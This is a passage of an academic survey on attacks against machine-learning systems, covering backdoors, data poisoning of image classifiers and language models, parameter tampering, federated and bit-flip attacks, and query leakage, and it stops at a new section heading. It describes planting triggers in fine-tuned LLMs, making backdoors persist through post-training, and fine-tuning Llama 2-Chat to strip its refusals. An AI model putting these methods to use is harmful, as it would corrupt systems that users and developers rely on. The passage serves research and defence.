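A backdoor does nothing until an input contains its trigger, so the attacker usually needs to control inputs twice, first to plant the backdoor during training and later to show the trigger to the finished model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, carried out both steps against face recognition. They added about 50 poisoned pictures to a training set of about 600,000, and the trigger then made the system return the attacker's chosen name more than 90% of the time. In one version the trigger was an ordinary pair of reading glasses, and an intruder had to wear that exact pair in front of the camera because a different pair did not work. Five poisoned examples were enough to plant a narrower backdoor that responded only to pictures very similar to one chosen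 image.

Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and evaluation data. This is slightly too strong, unless the absence of a feature counts as a backdoor trigger. The 2006 attack on Polygraph also required control of both, because the attacker put irrelevant features into the training samples and then left them out of the real attack.

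*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", small patterns that push many different inputs towards one label in a model that nobody has poisoned. Even in image classifiers adversarially trained with a small budget, a search found patterns that worked more than 70% of the time and were no larger than typical planted triggers. Using such a pattern is evasion, so the attacker needs access only at evaluation time.

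### When users set off the behaviour

The attacker may not have to present the trigger either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a user's own request could contain the file path that set off the backdoor. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trigger with a whole task. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and adds examples whose answers mention a chosen word or a member of a chosen category, such as years or place names. After fine-tuning, anyone who asks for a poem may receive the planted content.

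The attacker could add 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones but could not alter the model's weights, the training algorithm or the instructions given to the model during use. Sun and colleagues tried 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 open-weight models, which had between 2 and 32 billion parameters. In poems of about 500 words, the planted content appeared 38.8% of the time on average. The most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time against 11 of the 12 models, and the highest rate was 91.5%. On average, the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

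The models did more than memorise the poisoned examples. When the attacker wanted them to mention a year, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the fine-tuned models used 39 on average. They generalised much less with the names of famous people, mostly repeating two or three from the poisoned examples.

These results may not generalise far. Average success was 22.0% on one story-writing task and 12.3% on another. All the clean examples came from other tasks, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the poisoned poems. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% when the whole model was fine-tuned. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison. But the learning rate was ten times higher with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that the learning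 rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

An attacker who relies on users in this way gives up control over when the behaviour occurs. This hardly matters to someone who wants a brand name in as many texts as possible, but it would matter a great deal to the intruder with the glasses, who needs the system to fail for one person and work normally for everyone else.

### The same backdoor under two threat models

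*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. The customer sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network, and the trainer sends back the parameters. The customer then measures the network's accuracy on held-out data and rejects the network if its accuracy is too low. A hostile trainer may add training examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the parameters by hand.

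Gu and colleagues mainly added examples, as Chen and colleagues did. They built a detector for US street signs that classified stop signs with a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so the customer's check would not have revealed the backdoor.

The two backdoors are similar, but the attackers have different powers. Chen and colleagues' attacker can only contribute data, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects it, and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Gu and colleagues' attacker controls the model and can test and retrain the network before delivering it.

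The defender's options also differ. In the first case, the poisoned pictures are in the defender's own training set, where a filter might find them. In the second, the customer's copy of the data is clean because the trainer added the poison elsewhere, and the customer can only examine the finished network. Defences that change how training works, such as splitting the data among many models, don't help if the attacker does the training.

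### One objective for both attacks

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, combined evasion and poisoning in a single optimisation problem. The attacker wants an input x to receive the label t, and may change both the input and the model:

choose x′ and θ′ to minimise ℓ(f(x′; θ′), t), subject to

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and

the average of |f(r; θ′) − f(r; θ)| over other inputs r ≤ δ

The first limit, ε, keeps the altered input close to the original, and the second, δ, keeps the altered model's behaviour on other inputs close to the original model's.

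If δ = 0, the model must behave as before, so the attacker can choose only x′, which gives the targeted evasion attack. This assumes that the other inputs cover everything the model might receive. If they are a finite sample that leaves out x, a model could match the original on all of them and still err on x. If ε = 0, then x′ = x, and the attacker must find parameters that give the unaltered input the label t, which is targeted poisoning. For a backdoor, the attacker adds the same change, the trigger, to many inputs and wants the label t for all of them.

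Pang and colleagues solved the problem by alternating between the two changes. They held the model fixed and improved the input with PGD, then held the input fixed and retrained the model on the original data mixed with copies of that input. The process usually settled within 20 rounds.

Changing both the input and the model achieved more than changing either alone. On photographs of skin lesions, the team limited each change to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is roughly what an attacker would need with that kind of change alone. The model's average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when only the input changed, about 0.4 when only the model changed, and above 0.8 when both did. On traffic signs, an input change of 0.05 on the same scale let the attacker cut the side effects on other inputs by nearly half. But those side effects were already small, since changing the model alone had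 lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

A simplified geometrical argument explains the interaction. To make the model misclassify an unaltered input, the attacker has to push the boundary between two labels outwards until it encloses that input. Any other input inside the resulting bulge changes label too. If the attacker also moves the input slightly towards the boundary, the bulge can be lower, and in many dimensions a slightly lower bulge has much less volume. For a shallow, round bulge in 50 dimensions, volume is roughly proportional to height to the power of 25.5, so lowering it by 5% removes nearly three-quarters of the volume.

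The attacker can also use this trade-off to avoid detection. On a subset of ImageNet, Pang and colleagues shifted part of the change from the model to the input. One detector's success at spotting altered inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while another's success at spotting altered models fell from 63% to 44%. An attacker who knows which detector the defender uses can put more of the change in the input or the model, whichever that detector does not check.

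Some of this evidence involves attackers who control more than inputs. Pang and colleagues call a model "poisoned" whether the attacker corrupted its training data or edited its parameters directly, and in their scenario the victim adopts a model the attacker built. The experiments did alter the model through training data, but the attacker ran the training and adjusted the input after every round. An attacker who can only contribute data could do this only on a substitute model. The results show that changes to the input and to the model reinforce each other, but they probably overstate how much an input-only attacker would gain.

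### Evasion and poisoning compared

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of access | Evaluation time, for every attacked input | Before or during training; a backdoor usually needs evaluation time as well |
| Knowledge needed | Parameters help most, but queries or a substitute model can stand in for them | Sometimes none of the model or the other data, as Chen and colleagues showed; some clean-label attacks need the model's internal features |
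| Persistence | Leaves no change in the model, though the same input may work repeatedly | Lasts as long as the parameters do, and sometimes survives further training |
| Who is affected | Whoever relies on the answer to the altered input | All users if the damage is general; otherwise, those affected by inputs that meet the attacker's condition |
| Cost | Anything from a few guesses to thousands of queries, often repeated for each new input | Getting examples into the data: 10 for Sun and colleagues, 250 documents for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor |
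| Chance of detection | Filters can check each input, and repeated queries may attract attention | Filters can search the data before training, but ordinary accuracy tests miss narrow attacks |

The effort the two attacks require is hard to compare because the attackers get different feedback. Someone attempting evasion can often see the model's answer and try again within seconds. Someone who poisons a dataset may wait months for the developer to train on it, and can't be sure that the poison got past the filters. But one successful poisoning can affect every later use of the model, while an evasion attack affects only the inputs that the attacker alters.

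How well a backdoor survives further training varies more than a table can show. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US street-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor by training the model directly against it.

Attackers can also try to make a backdoor survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack called P-Trojan, in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that the gradients for learning the backdoor and for learning ordinary tasks point in similar directions. Ordinary fine-tuning is then less likely to undo the backdoor. The paper also concludes from its experiments that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it survives harmless post-training.

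### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors in outsourced networks to remain a threat even if someone found a remedy for adversarial examples, because a neural network is supposed to treat inputs differently depending on their properties. Later experiments with adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, have given mixed results against poisoning, depending largely on the kind of poison.

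It works well against poison that slightly alters many correctly labelled images to cause general damage. Suppose the attacker changes each training image by at most ε. The original image is then within ε of the poisoned one, so a model that handles every change of that size also handles the original. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, expressed this as a bound that holds for any model:

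average loss on the original data ≤ average, over the poisoned data, of the largest loss within ε

Adversarial training is meant to minimise the right-hand side. Tao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against six attacks with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the poisoned images gave between 9% and 61% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 95% without poison. Adversarial training gave between 83% and 87%, about the same as it achieves on clean data. Random noise of the same size helped much less.

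One of the six attacks only added a fixed random pattern to every image, with a different pattern for each class. It took about six seconds to prepare and cut the accuracy of ordinary training to 10%, evidently because the network learned the patterns instead of the image content. An earlier attack that solved a two-level optimisation problem took about five days to prepare and cut accuracy to 16%.

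The bound does not cover backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that adversarial training made backdoor attacks more successful. The attacker put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the target class and all correctly labelled. With adversarial training, the backdoor's success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely on strong features that small changes cannot erase, such as a sticker that always accompanies one label. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer preferred the narrower account that robust models more readily pick up triggers consistent with a class, rather than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

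The same study found that two methods for filtering poisoned data worked less well with adversarially trained networks, while a method for removing backdoors after training worked better. However, the poison in these comparisons also changed from wrongly labelled to correctly labelled, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. With L∞ perturbations, the sticker backdoor became more effective as the budget grew to 12/255. Weng and colleagues used 8/255, which is within this range. At 16/255 the backdoor almost stopped working, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70%.

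Moving pixels around during training, instead of changing their values, cut the sticker's success rate from 100% to 3% and left clean accuracy at 84%. Gao and colleagues think this is because moving pixels distorts the trigger. The method worked less well when the trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture, but L∞ training with a budget of only 4/255 cut that backdoor's success rate from 98% to 5%. Gao and colleagues combined the two methods because a defender won't know the trigger in advance. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination cut the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%.

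*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also found that PGD training reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) nevertheless sums up earlier work by saying that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. That is true of some combinations of training and trigger, but Gao and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule.

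Adversarial training seems less useful for repairing a model that has already been poisoned. Pang and colleagues retrained their jointly attacked models on adversarial examples. On the skin-lesion task, ordinary PGD attacks then succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with the largest perturbation allowed. Inputs prepared along with the poisoned model still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, with a perturbation about one-thirtieth as large.

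An attacker can also poison the training data so that adversarial training fails. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) called this a stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.05 in the direction of the correct label, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. Adversarial training against changes of that size normally teaches the model to ignore the feature, because a change of 0.1 can reverse it. But if the attacker first raises the feature to 0.15 in the training data, it still averages 0.05 in the right direction after the worst change, so the model learns to rely on it. On new data the feature is back at 0.05, and a change of 0.1 reverses it. Since this attack needs altered inputs at both stages, it is another exception to Vassilev and colleagues' statement about backdoors.

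On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 35.4%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only that figure would think the model had improved. But the attacker had to alter most of the dataset, and the attack had almost no effect when 80% of the images were clean. Training with a larger budget of 14/255 restored accuracy under attack to 48.6%, with 80.0% on unaltered images.

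## Why control of the model is left out

The hostile trainer in *BadNets* could have set the network's parameters directly. Most research on evasion and poisoning assumes that the attacker cannot do this. The usual arguments for this assumption are that an attacker who controls the model can succeed trivially, that ordinary computer security already deals with such control, and that it has little to do with learning.

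### A contest the defender cannot win

In the games that Barreno and colleagues defined, the attacker can affect the parameters only through the defender's learning algorithm. An attacker who controls the model bypasses that algorithm, so the outcome is the same whichever one the defender chose. For example, the attacker can set the score for "replica" to zero both in a spam filter that screens its training mail and in one that trains on all of it. Such a game cannot show that one way of learning is safer than another, which is usually what researchers want to know.

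An attacker who can write anything to the model makes the contest trivial, but so does one who writes all the training data. For training data, researchers kept the attacker and limited how much it could write. Changes to a model's parameters can be limited too. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses an attack that overwrites the parameters directly but limits the size of the change relative to the size of the parameters. On a linear classifier of handwritten digits, a change half as large as the parameters cut accuracy from 92.4% to 69.8%, and a change as large as the parameters cut it to 21.5%. The triviality argument therefore rules out unlimited control of the model, but leaves open whether limited control is worth studying.

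### What signatures can and cannot protect

Vassilev and colleagues note that AI systems also face attacks on the platforms that run them, but leave those attacks to traditional cybersecurity. Access control limits who can change a model file, and digital signatures reveal changes. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who loads the model recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. If an attacker has altered even one word score, the check fails. The same method works equally well for a spam filter, a language model or a spreadsheet. Inputs have no comparable protection, because a mail service has to accept messages from strangers.

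But a signature shows only that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. The signer may have been dishonest or may have signed a model that was already corrupt, and the check does not cover changes made in memory after the model loads. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and that it may be difficult to decide which parts of that system to trust.

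Surveys differ on where to draw this boundary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude platform attacks but include "model poisoning", in which the attacker changes the parameters directly. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues listed corruption of the model as part of the attack surface but did not cover trusted computing platforms, which are meant to prevent it. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, consider it outdated to look only at learning algorithms and their training data. Seven of the 52 papers on threats that they reviewed concerned the surrounding system.

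### What is peculiar to learning

Papernot also gives the best reason for concentrating on inputs. People expect a model's predictions to be correct even on untrusted inputs. He describes an insurer's model that sorts applicants into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If someone submits the records of a patient whose only problem is nearsightedness, the model has to choose a group even though none fits. It would fail even if it had learned its training distribution perfectly. Overwriting a file, by contrast, can break any program, so it reveals little about learning in particular.

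Learned parameters are harder to inspect than source code, however. A programmer can often find a suspicious instruction by reading the code, but nobody can read millions of weights in the same way. Repeating the training is not a simple check either, because training usually involves randomness, and a second run may produce different weights even if nobody tampered with the first. Vassilev and colleagues mention this randomness as an obstacle to verifying training software. They also describe an attack in which someone manipulates the random choices made during training to lower a network's accuracy on selected classes. Studying inputs separately is justified, but tampering with a model is not an ordinary file-security problem.

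### How much control poisoning gives back

Excluding control of the model would mean little if an attacker could produce any parameters they wanted by choosing the training data. For a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, we can calculate what this would require.

Let θ* be the parameters the attacker wants, and let g be the average gradient of the loss at θ* over n clean examples. Training on the clean data alone would move the parameters away from θ*, in the direction −g. The attacker adds m examples whose average gradient at θ* is h. The gradient of the total loss is then

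n·g + m·h

If the loss is convex, θ* minimises the total exactly when this sum is zero, so the attacker needs

h = −(n/m)·g

The poisoned gradients must cancel the clean ones. If no permitted example has a gradient longer than G, their average cannot be longer than G either, which gives

m/n ≥ ‖g‖/G

Suppose the clean gradient has length 0.5 and the longest gradient of any single example is 10. The attacker then needs at least 0.5/10 = 0.05 poisoned examples per clean one, or 5 per 100. Five are enough only if some permitted example has a gradient of length 10 pointing exactly opposite to the clean gradient. If the largest gradient component any permitted example has in that direction is 2, the attacker needs at least 25 per 100.

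G has no limit for some learners. In the earlier example, an attacker doubled an estimate of average message length by adding one message of 10,100 words. At the target of 200, the gradients of the 99 clean messages added up to 99 × 100 = 9,900, and the long message cancelled them with a gradient of 200 − 10,100 = −9,900. Lu and colleagues show that least-squares regression in general is vulnerable in this way. If the attacker can choose any example, any share of poison above zero can produce any parameters.

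Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, is harder to control. Target parameters are often larger than the clean data support, so training on clean data would shrink them. To prevent this, the attacker needs examples that push the parameters to grow. Only examples that the target model already classifies correctly do this, and their effect is weak because the model already fits them well. The dot product of an example's gradient with the target parameters cannot fall below about −0.28. If it averages 0.14 over the clean data, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones to produce the target.

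*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for moving a trained model towards a target model. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the target's, adds it to the poison, and repeats. For convex losses with suitable regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameters), the trained model converges to any target that some training data could produce.

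They also calculated a lower bound on how many poisoned examples any attack would need. If another model fits the clean data better than the attacker's target model does, the poisoned examples have to make up the difference, and each can make up only a limited amount. On census data with 15,682 training examples, they tried to make a linear classifier label groups of low-income people as high-income. Their attack used between 1,866 and 2,163 poisoned examples, or 12 to 14 per 100 clean ones, and cut accuracy on each group from 100% to 0.5% or less. The lower bounds were between 1,667 and 1,863, so an attack with the same target models could not have used many fewer examples. On two image tasks the gap was wider, and the attack sometimes used about twice the lower bound. This attacker knew all the clean data and could choose any features and labels for the poisoned examples.

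Neural networks do not have convex losses, so although the gradients must still cancel at the target parameters, training may settle at another point where they also cancel. Lu and colleagues tested how closely poisoning could reproduce an overwritten model in practice. They first overwrote a trained model's parameters to lower its accuracy, then adjusted poisoned images until their gradients nearly cancelled the clean gradient at those parameters, and finally retrained from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last column uses the amount of poison at their estimated threshold, between 98 and 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones.

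| Model and images | Parameters overwritten | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | 100 per 100 | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

Matching the overwritten model took about as much poison as clean data, but a small amount caused much of the damage. Part of that damage came from images no camera could produce. When the team restricted the poison to the range of the real digits, the logistic-regression loss at a poison rate of 3 per 100 fell by about half.

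*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses the same threshold to compare individual targets. It looks for parameters that make the model misclassify a particular input, and calculates the smallest poison budget that could produce them. A smaller budget suggests that the input is easier to attack.

An attacker rarely needs one exact set of parameters, though. Many sets would let a given advertisement through or produce gibberish after a trigger. This helps explain how Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with 0.00016% of the training data, even though reproducing a chosen model can take more than 10%.

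Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* how precisely an attacker can control a model by supplying all its training data. They trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase according to how training on it would affect chosen weights in GPT-2, a small language model. After GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases, the signs of the changes in a 21-by-21 patch of its output weights formed a QR code. The patch held 441 of the model's more than 100 million weights. The method also depended on knowing the training procedure, since it worked with one common optimiser, Adam, but failed with plain gradient descent.

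*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives defenders a way to calculate, after each training step, a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, given the attacker's budget. If every setting within those limits gives the same answer to an input, no poisoning within that budget can change it. An attacker who controls the model faces no such limits unless something outside the learning process imposes them.

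### Bought and downloaded models

Grosse and colleagues found in their survey that many organisations use parameters that somebody else wrote. A hostile supplier can write the whole parameter file and sign it, so the signature check succeeds. The buyer can still examine the model before using it.

One method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same label to many different inputs, since an unusually small pattern may be a planted trigger. Another trains a second model to tell clean networks from corrupted ones, which requires thousands of example networks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such methods generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, and designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning remains "a critical open problem".

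*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a single mathematical model for an insider who corrupts part of the data and an outside trainer who delivers only the final weights. In both cases, the attacker's burden is measured by the fraction of examples poisoned and by the strength of the trigger, because a stronger trigger is more visible. This simplification is reasonable if the trainer plants the backdoor by poisoning the data, but a trainer can also plant one in other ways.

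In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin inserted backdoors without using poisoned examples. They edited a finished network's weights so that certain neurons respond to a trigger in the input and push the output towards the attacker's chosen label. The backdoors worked more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four network designs, and evaded many methods of detecting or removing backdoors. An attacker who edits weights directly can adjust them to avoid the traces that poisoning tends to leave. Further training on trusted data may weaken such a backdoor, but the dependable remedy is to train from scratch, which someone buying a finished model presumably wanted to avoid.

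In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that inspection can fail completely to reveal a backdoor. Their first construction adds a hidden signature check to any classifier. When the attacker slightly changes an input so that it carries a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who reads the classifier's code or weights might still notice the added check.

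The second construction also hides the backdoor from someone who inspects the model's weights, but it applies only to particular simple kinds of network that use random features. The attacker replaces the random numbers used in training with specially chosen ones and then trains the model honestly. In the main version, anyone who could efficiently distinguish the result from a clean model, even with all the weights and training data, could also solve a continuous version of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The guarantee depends on that assumption. The buyer's one remaining defence is to supply the random numbers and verify that the trainer used them as agreed. Nobody has proved the same result for ordinary deep networks, but the existing proof rules out a general method for certifying a delivered model by examining it.

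### Federated updates, flipped bits and open weights

Federated learning lets outsiders change the model's parameters. If the server takes a plain average of the clients' updates, an attacker who controls one client can choose the result. Suppose nine honest clients each send an update of +1 for a parameter, and the attacker wants to lower it by 1. The attacker sends −19, and the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

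A server can discard unusual updates or limit the size of updates. Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers can get past filters by making their updates look normal, and that size limits usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the malicious clients stop taking part, although they last longer in parameters the model rarely uses.

In personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model, a client can do as much harm by corrupting its data and then following the rules as by sending malicious updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems that satisfy certain guarantees of learning accurately. It is harder to tell whether the same holds for neural networks. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the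 parameters of a typical network, so many malicious updates match no image.

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker calculated a malicious update at every training step and then searched for images that would produce a similar one. In some settings, poisoning 1% of the data reduced a network to random guessing. Overall, the images were less effective than the updates they imitated. The attacker also saw the current weights at each step and made new poison to suit them, which someone who leaves a comment on a web page cannot do.

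Memory faults give an attacker much cruder access. In Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may hold another program's data. In a common 32-bit number format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Storing weights as small integers prevents such extreme jumps, but Rakin, He and Fan found in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) that flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million cut such a network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. A signature on the stored file does not detect changes made in memory. Error-correcting memory repairs many isolated flips, and a system can periodically recompute the hash of the weights it is using to detect changes.

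Anyone who changes the parameters of an open-weight model owns the copy they change. A signature cannot stop them, because nobody else needs to accept the altered file. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, for less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests. Fine-tuning services also let customers change a model's parameters, but with restrictions.

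The developer's remaining defence is to make the change take more work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user placed in the prompt. This result also weakens the claim that an attacker who controls the model always wins easily. No training method can stop an attacker with unlimited resources from rewriting a model, but the amount of work required can depend on how the model was trained.

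### One secret, three kinds of access

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly compare attacks with the same goal but different kinds of access. The attacker wants a secret from someone else's training record, such as a Social Security number, and knows the form of the record, for instance "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number that follows.

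The attacker adds records that open the same way as the victim's but end in random numbers. During training, the attacker raises the model's loss on these decoys, while the victim's record lowers the loss on the secret number. As a result, the model assigns a high probability to the secret number and low probabilities to similar ones. The attacker can then prompt the finished model with the opening to have it complete the sentence.

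An attacker with access to the training process changes the loss function so that training moves the model away from the decoys. This is less than full model control, since the attacker never writes the weights directly. In the federated version, one of ten clients changes the loss on its own machine and submits the resulting update. An attacker who controls only the data has to get the same effect from ordinary training. They put a few extra tokens in front of each decoy, chosen using a substitute model so that the gradient for learning the decoy points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the altered loss.

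The study targeted 100 artificial secrets in each model. The table shows how many of them the model assigned a probability above 0.5, which would give the attacker at least a 75% chance of seeing the secret in two attempts:

| Model | Altered loss function | One of ten clients | Data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, 82 million parameters | 99% | 85% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 100% | 100% | 76% |
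| Llama 2, 7 billion | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Without an attack, the figure was 0% or 1% in ordinary training and at most 7% in the federated setting. Access to the training process clearly helped the attacker on the small models but made almost no difference on the large ones. Model size may not explain this difference, because the team trained all the weights of the small models but only a small set of added parameters in the Llama models.

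The conditions favoured the attacker. Each model went through its data 20 times, which encourages memorisation, and the substitute model had the same architecture as the victim's. The attack also depended on the amount of poison. In a test with one secret, 50 decoys barely worked, 100 worked best, and 500 or more weakened the attack.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each record by clipping gradients and adding noise. It stopped the model from producing the secret, but the attacker could still compare the model's loss on candidate numbers and look for one whose neighbours all had much higher losses. This ranked the true number first only when the noise was too low to give any formal privacy guarantee. With enough noise to give a guarantee, the secret reached only the top 50 or top 100 candidates, and the model's validation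 loss was more than five times that of the model trained with less noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence against very weak privacy settings than against differential privacy.

### Separate threat models

Defenders of the exclusion can accept all these cases and reply that each needs its own threat model. A hardware attacker is limited by the number of bits they can flip, a federated attacker by the share of clients they control, and someone altering an open-weight model by computing time. A supplier may have no meaningful limit on what they can write into the model, so the threat model has to specify what inspection the backdoor must survive. Putting these attackers in the same threat model as someone who sends spam would make it hard to say what any defence had achieved.

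This reply is convincing for a research claim, but it is less reassuring to the operator of a real system, who may face several of these attackers at once. A guarantee against one attacker can depend on the absence of another. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, trains many models on separate parts of the data so that each poisoned example can affect only one vote. If a company builds all those models from the same downloaded network and that network contains a backdoor, every model may inherit it, and the attacker can win the vote without adding any training examples.

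## Why control of the outputs is left out, and what reading them reveals

An attacker who can change a model's answers needs neither poisoned data nor a backdoor. Suppose a mail company runs its spam filter on one server and delivers mail from another. The filter labels an advertisement "spam", but someone with access to the network between the two servers changes the label to "legitimate", and the second server delivers it.

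The filter's output f(x; θ) was correct, but the mail server acted on a different value that the attacker had chosen. Even a perfect filter would not have prevented this. The fault lies in the channel between the servers, or in the software that accepted a verdict without checking its source.

Ordinary security has a remedy for this. The filter can attach an authentication code to each verdict, a short value computed with a secret key that only the two servers share. The code has to be computed from both the message and the verdict, or the attacker could copy a genuine "legitimate" verdict and its code from a harmless email and attach them to the advertisement. The same method would work if a person read the mail and typed the verdicts.

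Researchers leave out control of the outputs for much the same reasons as control of the model, and the reasons are stronger here. Tampering with learned parameters raises problems peculiar to learning because the parameters are hard to inspect. Tampering with an output is easier to check for, since a verdict is a single word that either matches what the filter sent or doesn't.

Tampering with a model's outputs is still a risk to the system as a whole. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues counted this as part of the attack surface in 2016 because they considered the whole path from sensor to action. In a car, a camera records a sign, software extracts features from the picture, the model outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker could interfere at any of these points. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, repeat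 this account but add that most attacks on learning systems take place while the system collects and processes its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive models, and writing outputs is not one of them.

### What an answer reveals

An attacker can usually read the outputs, however, because most services exist to give answers to strangers. Those answers can guide a search for the model's errors, as in the query-based evasion attacks described earlier. How much the answers help depends on their form.

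Suppose a spam filter gives each of 1,000 words a score, which is one of 1,024 possible values. If the filter reports the total score of every message, an attacker can learn all the word scores in 1,000 queries by sending each word on its own.

If the filter reports only "spam" or "legitimate", the attacker learns at most one bit per query, because a yes-or-no answer is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Each of the 1,000 scores has 1,024 possible values and so takes 10 bits to specify, which means the attacker needs at least 10,000 queries to identify them all. Even unlimited queries can't reveal the overall scale of the scores if the threshold is zero, since doubling every score would leave every verdict the same, but a spammer who only wants to get past the filter doesn't need to know the scale.

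*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also concludes that scores and probabilities carry more information per query than labels, though an attacker with enough queries may need only the labels. This is why it was a mistake for Proofpoint to put its model's scores in message headers.

A service that returns only text can reveal far more than one that returns only labels. A label chosen from a thousand categories carries at most about 10 bits, while an answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to 7,800. The real figure is much lower because most words in an ordinary answer are predictable, but a single reply can still contain a worked solution, a piece of code or a passage from the training data.

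### Copying a model

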